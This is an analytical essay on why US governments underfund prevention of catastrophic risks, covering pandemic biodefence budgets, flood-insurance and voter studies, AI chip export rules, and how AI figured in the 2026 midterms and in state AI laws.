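Some precautions restrict work that might prevent a disaster. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. They may help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (NSABB 2016).

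The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. The project's leader described the eight-month study in a presentation to the board (Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). It had three main parts:

- a quantitative assessment of the risk from laboratory accidents
- a partly quantitative assessment of security risks
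- an assessment of the benefits

The study measured how much the research changed the risk compared with research on natural versions of the same viruses. As an invented example, suppose that work on a natural virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic, and that work on a modified version has a 3 in 10,000 chance. If a pandemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, the additional 2 in 10,000 chance amounts to 500 extra expected deaths a year. To pass a full cost-benefit analysis, the research would have to save at least 500 lives a year that work on natural viruses could not.

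It is hard to estimate how many lives an experiment will save, because its results might speed up a vaccine or have no practical use for decades. The chance that someone steals or misuses a virus is also much harder to estimate than the chance of a spill. Combining all three parts into a single benefit-cost ratio would have required a number for each, and the least reliable number could have decided the result. Keeping the parts separate avoided this problem but left officials to weigh them without a common unit.

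Even the accident estimates needed better evidence. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, called for more basic research on laboratory safety after their company had finished the assessment. Outsiders had less than a month to review a thousand pages, so Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, commented only on the chapter about accidents.

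NIH also paid for a separate ethical analysis. This was sensible, since a benefit-cost ratio would not show whether it is fair to expose people around the world to a risk they never agreed to.

The advisory board, NSABB, drew on the assessment in May 2016 when it recommended how the government should evaluate proposed experiments. In December 2017 NIH lifted the funding pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services began to review the riskiest proposals individually. The assessment probably influenced this review process, but it did not settle whether the research as a whole was worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy.

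### Three AI rules from the Commerce Department

Executive Order 12866 exempts many foreign affairs rules from review, but not rules on exporting ordinary commercial goods. Therefore, the Commerce Department's controls on AI chips are a fair test of whether agencies count catastrophic risks from AI. There is no clear evidence that Commerce put a dollar value on avoiding a catastrophe in either of its two main chip rules since January 2025, or in the reporting rule it proposed in 2024.

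The reporting rule would have required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government regularly about their training plans, security and safety tests. Its benefits would have been especially hard to value because a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. An analyst would have had to estimate how often the reports would reveal a serious danger that officials would otherwise miss, and how often officials would then act in time. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

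That month, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued a rule expanding export controls on advanced chips and on model weights, the learned numbers in a trained AI system (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, and their objections seem to have influenced this decision more than any new estimate of the risk.

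OIRA received a planned replacement for the 2025 rule in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule that formally cancelled most of the 2025 rule, including its classification for model weights. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip export limits by renting computing power abroad.

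In its announcement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) justifies the rule on national security grounds and gives no estimate of deaths or damage avoided. The agency also did not quantify how much computing power China had obtained remotely, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Such an estimate is possible, since the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected China to have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million.

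To value the catastrophe avoided, an analyst would need to estimate how much of that computing power the rule would remove and how this would change the risk. The second estimate is much harder, and the rule could even increase the risk. Slower progress in China might give everyone more time to make AI safe, but it might also encourage Chinese developers to take fewer precautions to catch up. Military grounds alone could still justify the rule.

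The public could not comment on the analysis before the rule took effect, because Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes this as a shortcut that agencies usually reserve for cases where waiting would cause harm. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, according to RAND (2024). RAND, a policy research organisation, carried out the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security.

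The Act's definitions differ from Shulman and Thornley's. Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the Act defines an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction. This leaves out the permanent collapse of civilisation, which Ord's definition includes. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. This could include disasters with far fewer than 5 billion deaths, so an official could not put a probability based on the Act's definition directly into Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

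RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, published in October 2024, covers six threats: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. Studying them together could help officials decide which deserve the most attention. NASA's study compared telescopes only with other telescopes, so it could not show whether spending the next $200 million on vaccines instead would save more lives.

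But a budget office would also need to know what each precaution costs and how much it lowers the risk. NASA's team had those figures for every telescope it considered. An assessment that covers only the dangers does not provide these figures, and it does not commit Congress to spend anything.

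## Why does work that passes the test get so little money and attention?

The world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI when Shulman and Thornley wrote. Toby Ord had estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The total has presumably grown since, but Shulman and Thornley would have the US alone spend up to $1 billion a year, more than ten times what the whole world was spending when they wrote. The only federal AI safety programme they mention is $20 million in research grants from the National Science Foundation.

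Biosecurity gets much more. Shulman and Thornley cite about $3 billion of US spending in 2019. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) gives $12.1 billion for 2022 and a request of $11.3 billion for 2023, spread over 16 departments and agencies. Most of the difference from 2019 probably comes from what each figure counts, since the budget office included a share of any programme that partly served biodefence. Extra COVID-19 services during the Omicron wave also raised the 2022 total.

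| Purpose | Requested for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | $5.9 billion |
| Response | $1.2 billion |
| Surveillance and detection | $0.64 billion |
| Prevention | $0.26 billion |
| Threat awareness, recovery and mitigation | $0.41 billion |
| Not categorised | $2.9 billion |

Prevention makes up only 2.3% of the total (the report's own summary says 6%), but that share understates spending on protection, since vaccines and stockpiles presumably count as preparedness. The surveillance budget is more worrying, because running the middle-sized version of the Nucleic Acid Observatory would cost $3.0 billion a year, nearly five times what the government requested for all surveillance and detection.

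### What became of the $88.2 billion

In March 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats. Most of Shulman and Thornley's biodefence budget comes from this request. About $81.7 billion was for health agencies and the rest was for the State Department and foreign aid. The money would have been mandatory funding, which doesn't depend on a new spending bill every year, so it could have continued after the public lost interest in pandemics. The request was about 0.5% of Cutler and Summers's estimate of what COVID-19 would cost the country.

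Congress didn't provide the requested money. That December it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a $1.7 trillion spending package. *Pandemic Preparedness Measures Passed as Part of FY 2023 Omnibus*, from the association of US medical schools (AAMC), describes the package's preparedness measures. The act set up a pandemic office and strengthened the collection of health data but brought no major new funding for preparedness, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). Shulman and Thornley count about $2 billion of new prevention spending in it, or 2% of the request. Congress also dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when Biden's Build Back Better bill became the Inflation Reduction Act.

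The requests then shrank. The administration asked for $20 billion over five years for 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and for $20 billion again for 2025. About half of the 2025 sum would have gone to the health department's emergency preparedness agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR's *FY 2025 President’s Request* shows no mandatory pandemic funding for 2023 or 2024, and the agency's regular budget was $3.6 billion in both years. Congress also let the main federal preparedness law expire in September 2023, which Lutter criticized in *Are U.S. Health Agencies Prepared for the Next Pandemic?* By the following March, most of the country and much of Congress had moved on, Axios (2024) reported. That month's spending bill offered small increases, such as $65 million more for the agency that develops vaccines and treatments with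 industry.

Early in 2025, the second Trump administration began to shrink or eliminate many biodefence programmes, according to the trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025). The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2025) described further cuts to public and global health in the 2026 budget request. In July 2026, ASPR (2026) estimated that funding at the proposed 2026 level would fall $33.5 billion short over five years, or nearly $7 billion a year, of what the government needs for medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. Agencies have an interest in large estimates of their own needs, but this estimate comes from an official plan that the government's own proposed budget would not fully fund.

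### From memory to budgets

Shulman thinks a key reason for the gap is that rare disasters are seldom prominent in people's minds when they vote or make decisions. After a massive flood, spending on flood defences rises, then falls as memories fade, even though the yearly chance of a flood stays the same throughout.

Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year. Just after a flood, residents ask candidates about the levees, and the winners vote for the money to strengthen them. Twenty years later, many residents have never seen a flood, candidates are arguing about schools, and the council can put off repairs without losing votes. If the council paid for levees only in the ten years after each flood, it would pay in roughly one year out of ten.

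This account is true only if people lose interest in a risk that hasn't changed, their interest affects how they vote, and politicians set budgets accordingly. These conditions may not hold. A council might keep funding levees because its engineers insist, whatever voters remember, or voters might care a great deal but not know what the council has done.

COVID-19 doesn't fit the simple version well. Biden made his request shortly after the Omicron wave, when pandemics were highly prominent, and Congress still refused, although it had paid for the emergency itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* reports that core public health funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, with substantial one-time supplements in response to COVID-19 and other incidents. Core funding rose in 2022 and 2023,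 and the agency's overall funding fell in 2024. This matches the predicted rise and fall, but the changes were small. Prominence seems to bring in money for responding to the current disaster much more readily than for preparing for the next one.

### What homeowners do after a flood

The clearest evidence on memory comes from flood insurance. Ordinary US home insurance doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for places that have just flooded. So if people buy more insurance after a flood, it's most likely because they now think another flood is more probable.

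Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases in more than 10,000 communities through 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007, allowing for national trends and lasting differences between places. After a flood, the number of policies per person rose by as much as 9%, then fell steadily until the effect was no longer detectable nine years later. The same thing happened when a community flooded a second time. These homeowners had little to learn from one more flood, since most communities had decades of records and maps showing which properties were in danger.

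Communities that stayed dry also bought more insurance if they shared a TV market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. Within a market, it didn't depend on how far away the flood was or whether the two places had similar flood histories. People seem to have reacted to the news of a flood without considering what it implied about their own homes.

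Gallagher (2014), in *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk*, can't tell how much of the decline is due to forgetting and how much to people moving. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, and a model based on migration rates could also match the pattern. The difference may not matter for a city budget, because a newcomer who never saw the flood votes much like a resident who has forgotten it. Gallagher contrasts floods with clusters of cancer cases, where house prices changed about as a model without forgetting predicts. All the cancer cases occurred within three years, so people didn't have to remember very far back.

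A 9% rise is also small. It turns 100 policies into 109 and leaves most uninsured people uninsured. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* reports that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones buy flood insurance, even though their premiums cover only two-thirds of their costs. Most of that shortfall remains after a flood, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation. In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Meyer and Kunreuther (2017) list amnesia as one of six biases behind poor preparation. The others include optimism and inertia, which can affect even people who remember past floods.

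### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) used data on federal disaster spending, disaster damage and votes to compare nearly every US county with itself across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain, and the difference between the two effects was unlikely to be due to chance.

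Preparedness was nevertheless very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and $15 in the long run. The long-run figure is rough, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. Both figures are also averages for projects the government had already chosen, so the next project would probably return less. Even so, the bottom of the range is well above $1. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

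In these results, voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops. Relief for whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, won no votes, although it followed the same disasters and the same news coverage. This suggests that prominence isn't all that matters, though the results are often taken as proof that voters forget about prevention. Healy and Malhotra split preparedness spending in the same way and found no detectable reward for either kind. But only 0.4% of that money went to individuals, so their estimate for individual payments is very imprecise. They also had no measure of media coverage.

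They also found that when damage in a county rose by 1%, relief spending rose by about 0.07%, while preparedness spending showed no clear change. So US counties don't usually see the surge in flood defences that Shulman describes. Such a surge may require a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005. After Katrina, Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control, and California's voters approved $4.1 billion for their own flood defences, which experts had called a "ticking time bomb" before the hurricane.

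Even in New Orleans, interest in flood protection faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The fall looks steeper than it was, because the earlier survey allowed two answers. The history of the levees is perhaps stronger evidence. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government set out to improve them by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit. Big construction projects run late for many reasons, but nobody in office seems to have suffered much politically for this delay.

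### Do voters really prefer relief?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) think political scientists have drawn the wrong conclusion from election results. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

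Survey respondents can support prevention without having to pay for it, and the wording may have encouraged them. They read that prevention is when government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which suggests that the spending works. Real votes partly support the survey result, though. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to them, or 82%, compared with 75% for legislative referendums in general. The sample is small, and officials may have timed some of these votes to follow disasters. Even so, this record would be surprising if voters didn't care about prevention.

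When Gilens and colleagues repeated part of the survey in 2023, a majority still put prevention first. But support for spending more on prevention had dropped by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the drop for relief. One would expect roughly this as COVID-19 receded, though two surveys can't establish the cause.

The election results and the surveys can be reconciled, because researchers tell people in a survey what the governor did. In a real election, hardly anyone knows that the county widened a drainage channel, while a family that received a relief payment knows about the payment. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may fail to reward prevention because they never hear about it. Politicians may then wrongly conclude that voters don't care much about prevention. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on research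 by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention, so voters still don't hear about it.

Results from a federal programme called Project Impact suggest that voters may reward preparedness work when they hear about it. In the late 1990s, the programme gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for local preparedness work involving businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats' vote share changed by 1.9% more in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive because they couldn't rule out other differences between the counties.

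All this supports a modified version of Shulman's explanation. Prevention gets little money and attention because voters seldom think about it, even though most favour it when asked. This is partly because they have forgotten, and probably at least as much because they never knew.

### Disasters too rare to remember

A city that neglects its levees eventually floods and gets a chance to do better, but no event in history has killed 5 billion people, so nobody has had a similar reminder of the risk of a global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley describe a psychological barrier, citing the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's work on risks too rare for people to learn from. Many people find it hard to appreciate how likely a global catastrophe is, or how large it would be. Shulman expects that whatever went wrong before COVID-19 will go wrong more badly with threats that nobody has faced before,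 such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people's concern grows much more slowly than the number of deaths, so a disaster's size doesn't make up for its rarity. Gallagher's homeowners behaved similarly about money, buying as much extra insurance after cheap floods as after expensive ones. A kind of disaster that kills 1,000 people every ten years and one that kills a million people every 10,000 years both kill 100 people a year on average, so a cost-benefit analysis that adds up expected deaths treats them the same. But if the larger disaster causes only ten times as much concern when it happens, it will get a hundredth as much concern over the long run.

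Insensitivity to numbers is a separate problem from salience. If it were the main obstacle, the worst catastrophes would stay underfunded even if they were widely discussed, and more publicity would help less than Shulman hopes.

### Disbelief, and doubt about what works

Officials' disbelief in the risk doesn't explain the neglect in general, because governments also neglect pandemics. Nobody in Congress in 2022 could doubt that a pandemic might kill a million Americans, because one just had. Disbelief explains more of the neglect of AI risk. The lowest superforecaster estimates of that risk are low enough that Shulman and Thornley's package fails a cost-benefit test, and an official who shares them has a good reason to refuse the money, however prominent the issue becomes.

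Doubt about what works is a separate explanation, since a person can fear a pandemic and still think the proposed programmes are useless. If such doubt were the main cause, proven measures would get money, and so would research into unproven ones. The programmes that Healy and Malhotra studied had an excellent record, yet spending on them, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly about terrorism, fell from $1.41 per person before the 1988 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. However, Healy and Malhotra did not publish their estimate of that record until 2009, after this decline.

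Some supporters of preparedness share the doubt. Lutter, of the Manhattan Institute, wants Congress to fund preparedness but also to insist on accountability, because he finds it "entirely unclear" whether the health agencies are ready. There is even less evidence about which measures would reduce the risks from AI and nuclear weapons. But if the government's main worry were not knowing what works, it would be spending heavily to find out, and $20 million in grants for AI safety is a small sum.

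### When everyone benefits

Shulman and Thornley describe reducing catastrophic risk as a collective action problem. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but it is in hardly anyone's interest to work for one, because whoever does bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit.

Almost all the benefit of their package would go to people other than those who campaign for it. If it cuts risk by 0.1 percentage points and a life is valued at $14.2 million, the package is worth about $2.2 trillion to Americans after subtracting its cost, before discounting. Someone who gives up a year to campaign for it and raises its chance of passing by 1 in 100,000 produces an expected gain to the country of about $22 million, of which their own share is 7 cents.

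The best explanation is probably that shared benefits keep spending on prevention low in ordinary years, and changes in attention make it rise and fall around that level. If shared benefits were the only cause, people would protect themselves well whenever they could keep the benefit, and public spending would be about as low just after a disaster as twenty years later. Flood insurance partly contradicts both predictions, since many homeowners don't buy it even though they would receive the payout, and purchases jump after a flood. But debris clearance fails to win votes, as we would expect from a collective action problem.

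Shared benefits also make it hard to organise. Farmers who have lost a crop can lobby for compensation, but the people whom a safer laboratory would save have no way of knowing who they are. If the lack of an organised constituency were decisive, money would go wherever some group stood to receive it, regardless of public attention. The vaccine agency's $65 million increase in 2024 fits this, since companies that develop vaccines had something to gain. But organised support was not enough to secure the $88.2 billion request, even though the same companies stood to gain far more from it and pandemic preparedness already had advocates in Washington.

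### Opponents and missing agencies

Industry opposition should block rules but not spending. Few companies have a reason to fight a government that wants to buy masks and vaccines from them, so something else must explain why the pandemic request failed. Industry opposition is a better explanation for the lack of AI regulation, since industry protested before the Trump administration decided not to enforce the 2025 chip rule. It is a weaker explanation for low spending on AI safety research, which does not by itself restrict what any company can build or sell. Blaming industry for those low budgets would call for evidence that lobbyists opposed the grants themselves.

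Putting an agency in charge of a danger does not guarantee more money or results. ASPR was already responsible for preparing for health emergencies, and Congress added a pandemic office in 2022, but ASPR's budget stayed flat and the preparedness law lapsed. NASA missed its explicit goal for finding asteroids. But an agency can keep working on a danger while the public is thinking about something else. ASPR was still calculating what pandemic defences would cost in 2026, long after most voters had stopped asking about them. When Livermore looked in 2022, advanced AI had no lead agency to do this kind of work.

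AI may be a better test of salience than COVID-19 was. Public attention to AI has grown without a catastrophe, so prevention does not have to compete with an emergency response for money.

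## Has AI risk become prominent in US politics, and has policy followed?

If low attention kept governments from acting on AI risk, we would expect them to have acted more in 2025 and 2026, when AI became a campaign issue. This is hard to test because people can pay attention to AI without thinking about catastrophe. Someone may tell a pollster that they worry about human extinction, yet not name AI as one of the country's main problems or expect a disaster.

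### Worry when a pollster asks

Comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, as Our World in Data notes. One exception is a question from the polling firm YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November (YouGov 2023), 36% in late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov 2025). Concern had therefore only returned to its late 2023 level.

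The question is also ambiguous. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that it's unclear whether people should consider how likely extinction is when they say how concerned they are. A person who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could reasonably answer either way.

Other worries have more clearly grown. Quinnipiac University (2026) has twice asked how AI will affect job opportunities. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the trend in workers' answers to a Gallup question.

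| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (June 2025) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024) | 47% (June 2025) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Technology could make my own job obsolete (Saad) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

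Not every measure of worry about AI and jobs has risen. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who told YouGov that AI would cut the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% to 31%.

### Ranking AI against other problems

Very few people name AI when they have to choose one problem. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, collects similar polls from just before the midterms. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) includes a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal. The table also includes a June poll from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) and an exit poll figure from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

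| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January to July 2026 | computers or technology is the top problem, unprompted | never above 1% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centres is the top issue for their vote, unprompted | under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI is the country's most important problem | 3% |
| The Argument, June | AI is one of their top two issues | 6% |
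| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

The exit poll figure is so much higher mainly because voters didn't have to rank AI against anything else, so the same person could call prices, healthcare and data centres all major factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in October.

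Even 3% is new for an issue that almost nobody voted on in 2024. AI ranked above crime and gun policy among battleground-state voters in the Times/Siena poll, although fewer than 1% chose it.

The Argument's poll is the most useful one for separating belief in AI extinction risk from the priority voters give AI. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two. About 7% of the voters who expect extinction therefore treat AI as a top issue, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else, and the difference may be due to rounding.

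These results are hard to interpret. Many respondents may not really believe what they told the pollster, or they may believe it but think that voting won't help. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, worried that only a crisis would make the issue more prominent. On this evidence, persuading more people that extinction is likely would not change their priorities much.

### What the candidates talked about

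Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on AI data centres.

Data centres had barely been an issue a year earlier, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that by November, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run ads against data centres or technology companies. Gina Hinojosa defeated the governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

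Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

Few of the complaints were about catastrophe. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry about a world moving too fast for them to control, rather than about any one thing AI was doing. That feeling is at least related to the fear of losing control of AI, but it is very different from a forecast of extinction. Hashim and colleagues mention one Montana ad in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause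 human extinction. The Democrats' House campaign committee put more effort into attacking Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers.

### What the campaign money achieved

By Gage's count, super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, spent $72.3 million on AI-related campaigns. Of that, industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Some of the groups that wanted stricter rules feared catastrophe, while others wanted to curb the power of AI companies.

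| Groups | Main funders | General-election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | lost all three competitive races it picked |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | four Democrats won, and four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | all their targets lost |

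These records aren't decisive, because the candidates' parties could explain most of the results. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Party alone correctly predicts eight of the nine Public First results that Gage lists. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance reported 11 wins out of 11, but these involved only ten opponents, since both groups targeted Husted, and nine of the ten were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat the national swing can't explain.

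The two main networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida House race. Leading the Future, the industry's network, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer.

The money could still affect policy even if it didn't change many votes. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects that members of Congress will now fear industry spending less. Politicians who believe AI money failed may behave differently even if the Republican candidates would have lost anyway.

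### Did AI move votes?

Hashim concluded that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. Chow (2026), however, argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres shaped key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' wins partly to anxiety about AI.

Some of the evidence for a large effect is weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. But Republicans in Congress generally favour data centres, so the count means little without a comparison with Republicans who won similar races.

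Comparing Democrats with other Democrats is better, because it mostly removes the effect of the national swing. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to gain from the issue. That is plausible, but candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new message.

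CBS News found that most Republican voters didn't want a data centre in their community either, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. AI was clearly the deciding issue in the ballot measures about it. Its effect on the congressional races was probably small and came mostly through anger about prices and corruption.

### Warnings from inside the industry

The most direct political appeals about catastrophic risk came from people who build AI. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

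Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

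If advanced AI would halve the ordinary death rate, a 90-day wait would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points to save more lives than are lost to the delay. Companies would have to wait again for each much stronger model, so the lives lost to delay could add up.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition, according to Axios in December 2026. The suspicion is reasonable because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one, and Anthropic has paid for political campaigns in favour of regulation. But the waiting period would burden the leading company most. A rule can also benefit Anthropic and still prevent more harm than it costs, so Sacks's objection is more a reason to examine the plan's details than to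 reject it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, had the opposite complaint about Amodei's September proposal. He welcomed it but wanted Anthropic to slow down without waiting for its competitors.

### What became law

| Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | federal ban on state AI regulation | collapsed in Congress |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | became law |
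| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | became law in a weaker form |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order against state AI laws | in force |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act in Congress | not passed by the midterms |
| November 2026 | 41 local measures on data centres | industry lost 40 |
| November 2026 | federal limits on remote access to advanced chips | in force |

The two state laws are the clearest action on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing these risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's bill originally went further, but the state's governor pushed to bring it closer to SB 53, as Transformer reported. Both laws mostly require disclosure, and neither lets a regulator block a dangerous model.

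The timing of these laws fits poorly with the salience explanation. California and New York acted in 2025, before data centres became a national campaign issue. General unease about AI was already growing, but hardly any voters were demanding safety plans from AI developers. A few committed legislators and advocates seem to have mattered more. The proposed federal ban on state regulation would have blocked the laws, but it failed within a day after Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a deal, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

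Congress did less in 2026, when attention was higher. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set federal rules for the most advanced models. Transformer covered it under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. State laws may eventually force Congress to act, because companies dislike following different rules in different states. A software industry group has already cited SB 53 as a reason for a single national framework, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Such a framework could be stricter than the state laws, or it could replace them with weaker rules.

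There is no sign of new federal money for AI safety research on the scale Shulman and Thornley proposed, up to $1 billion a year. Nearly everything in the table regulates companies or limits what they can build.

The local data centre measures could have the largest effect on AI development. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. A slower build-out might give safety researchers more time. It might also send data centres to other states or countries, as the technology journalist Casey Newton warned, and some of those countries may supervise AI less. Voters in Ohio and Florida were mostly not deciding on the basis of these possible effects.

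### Pandemics lost attention and kept a budget

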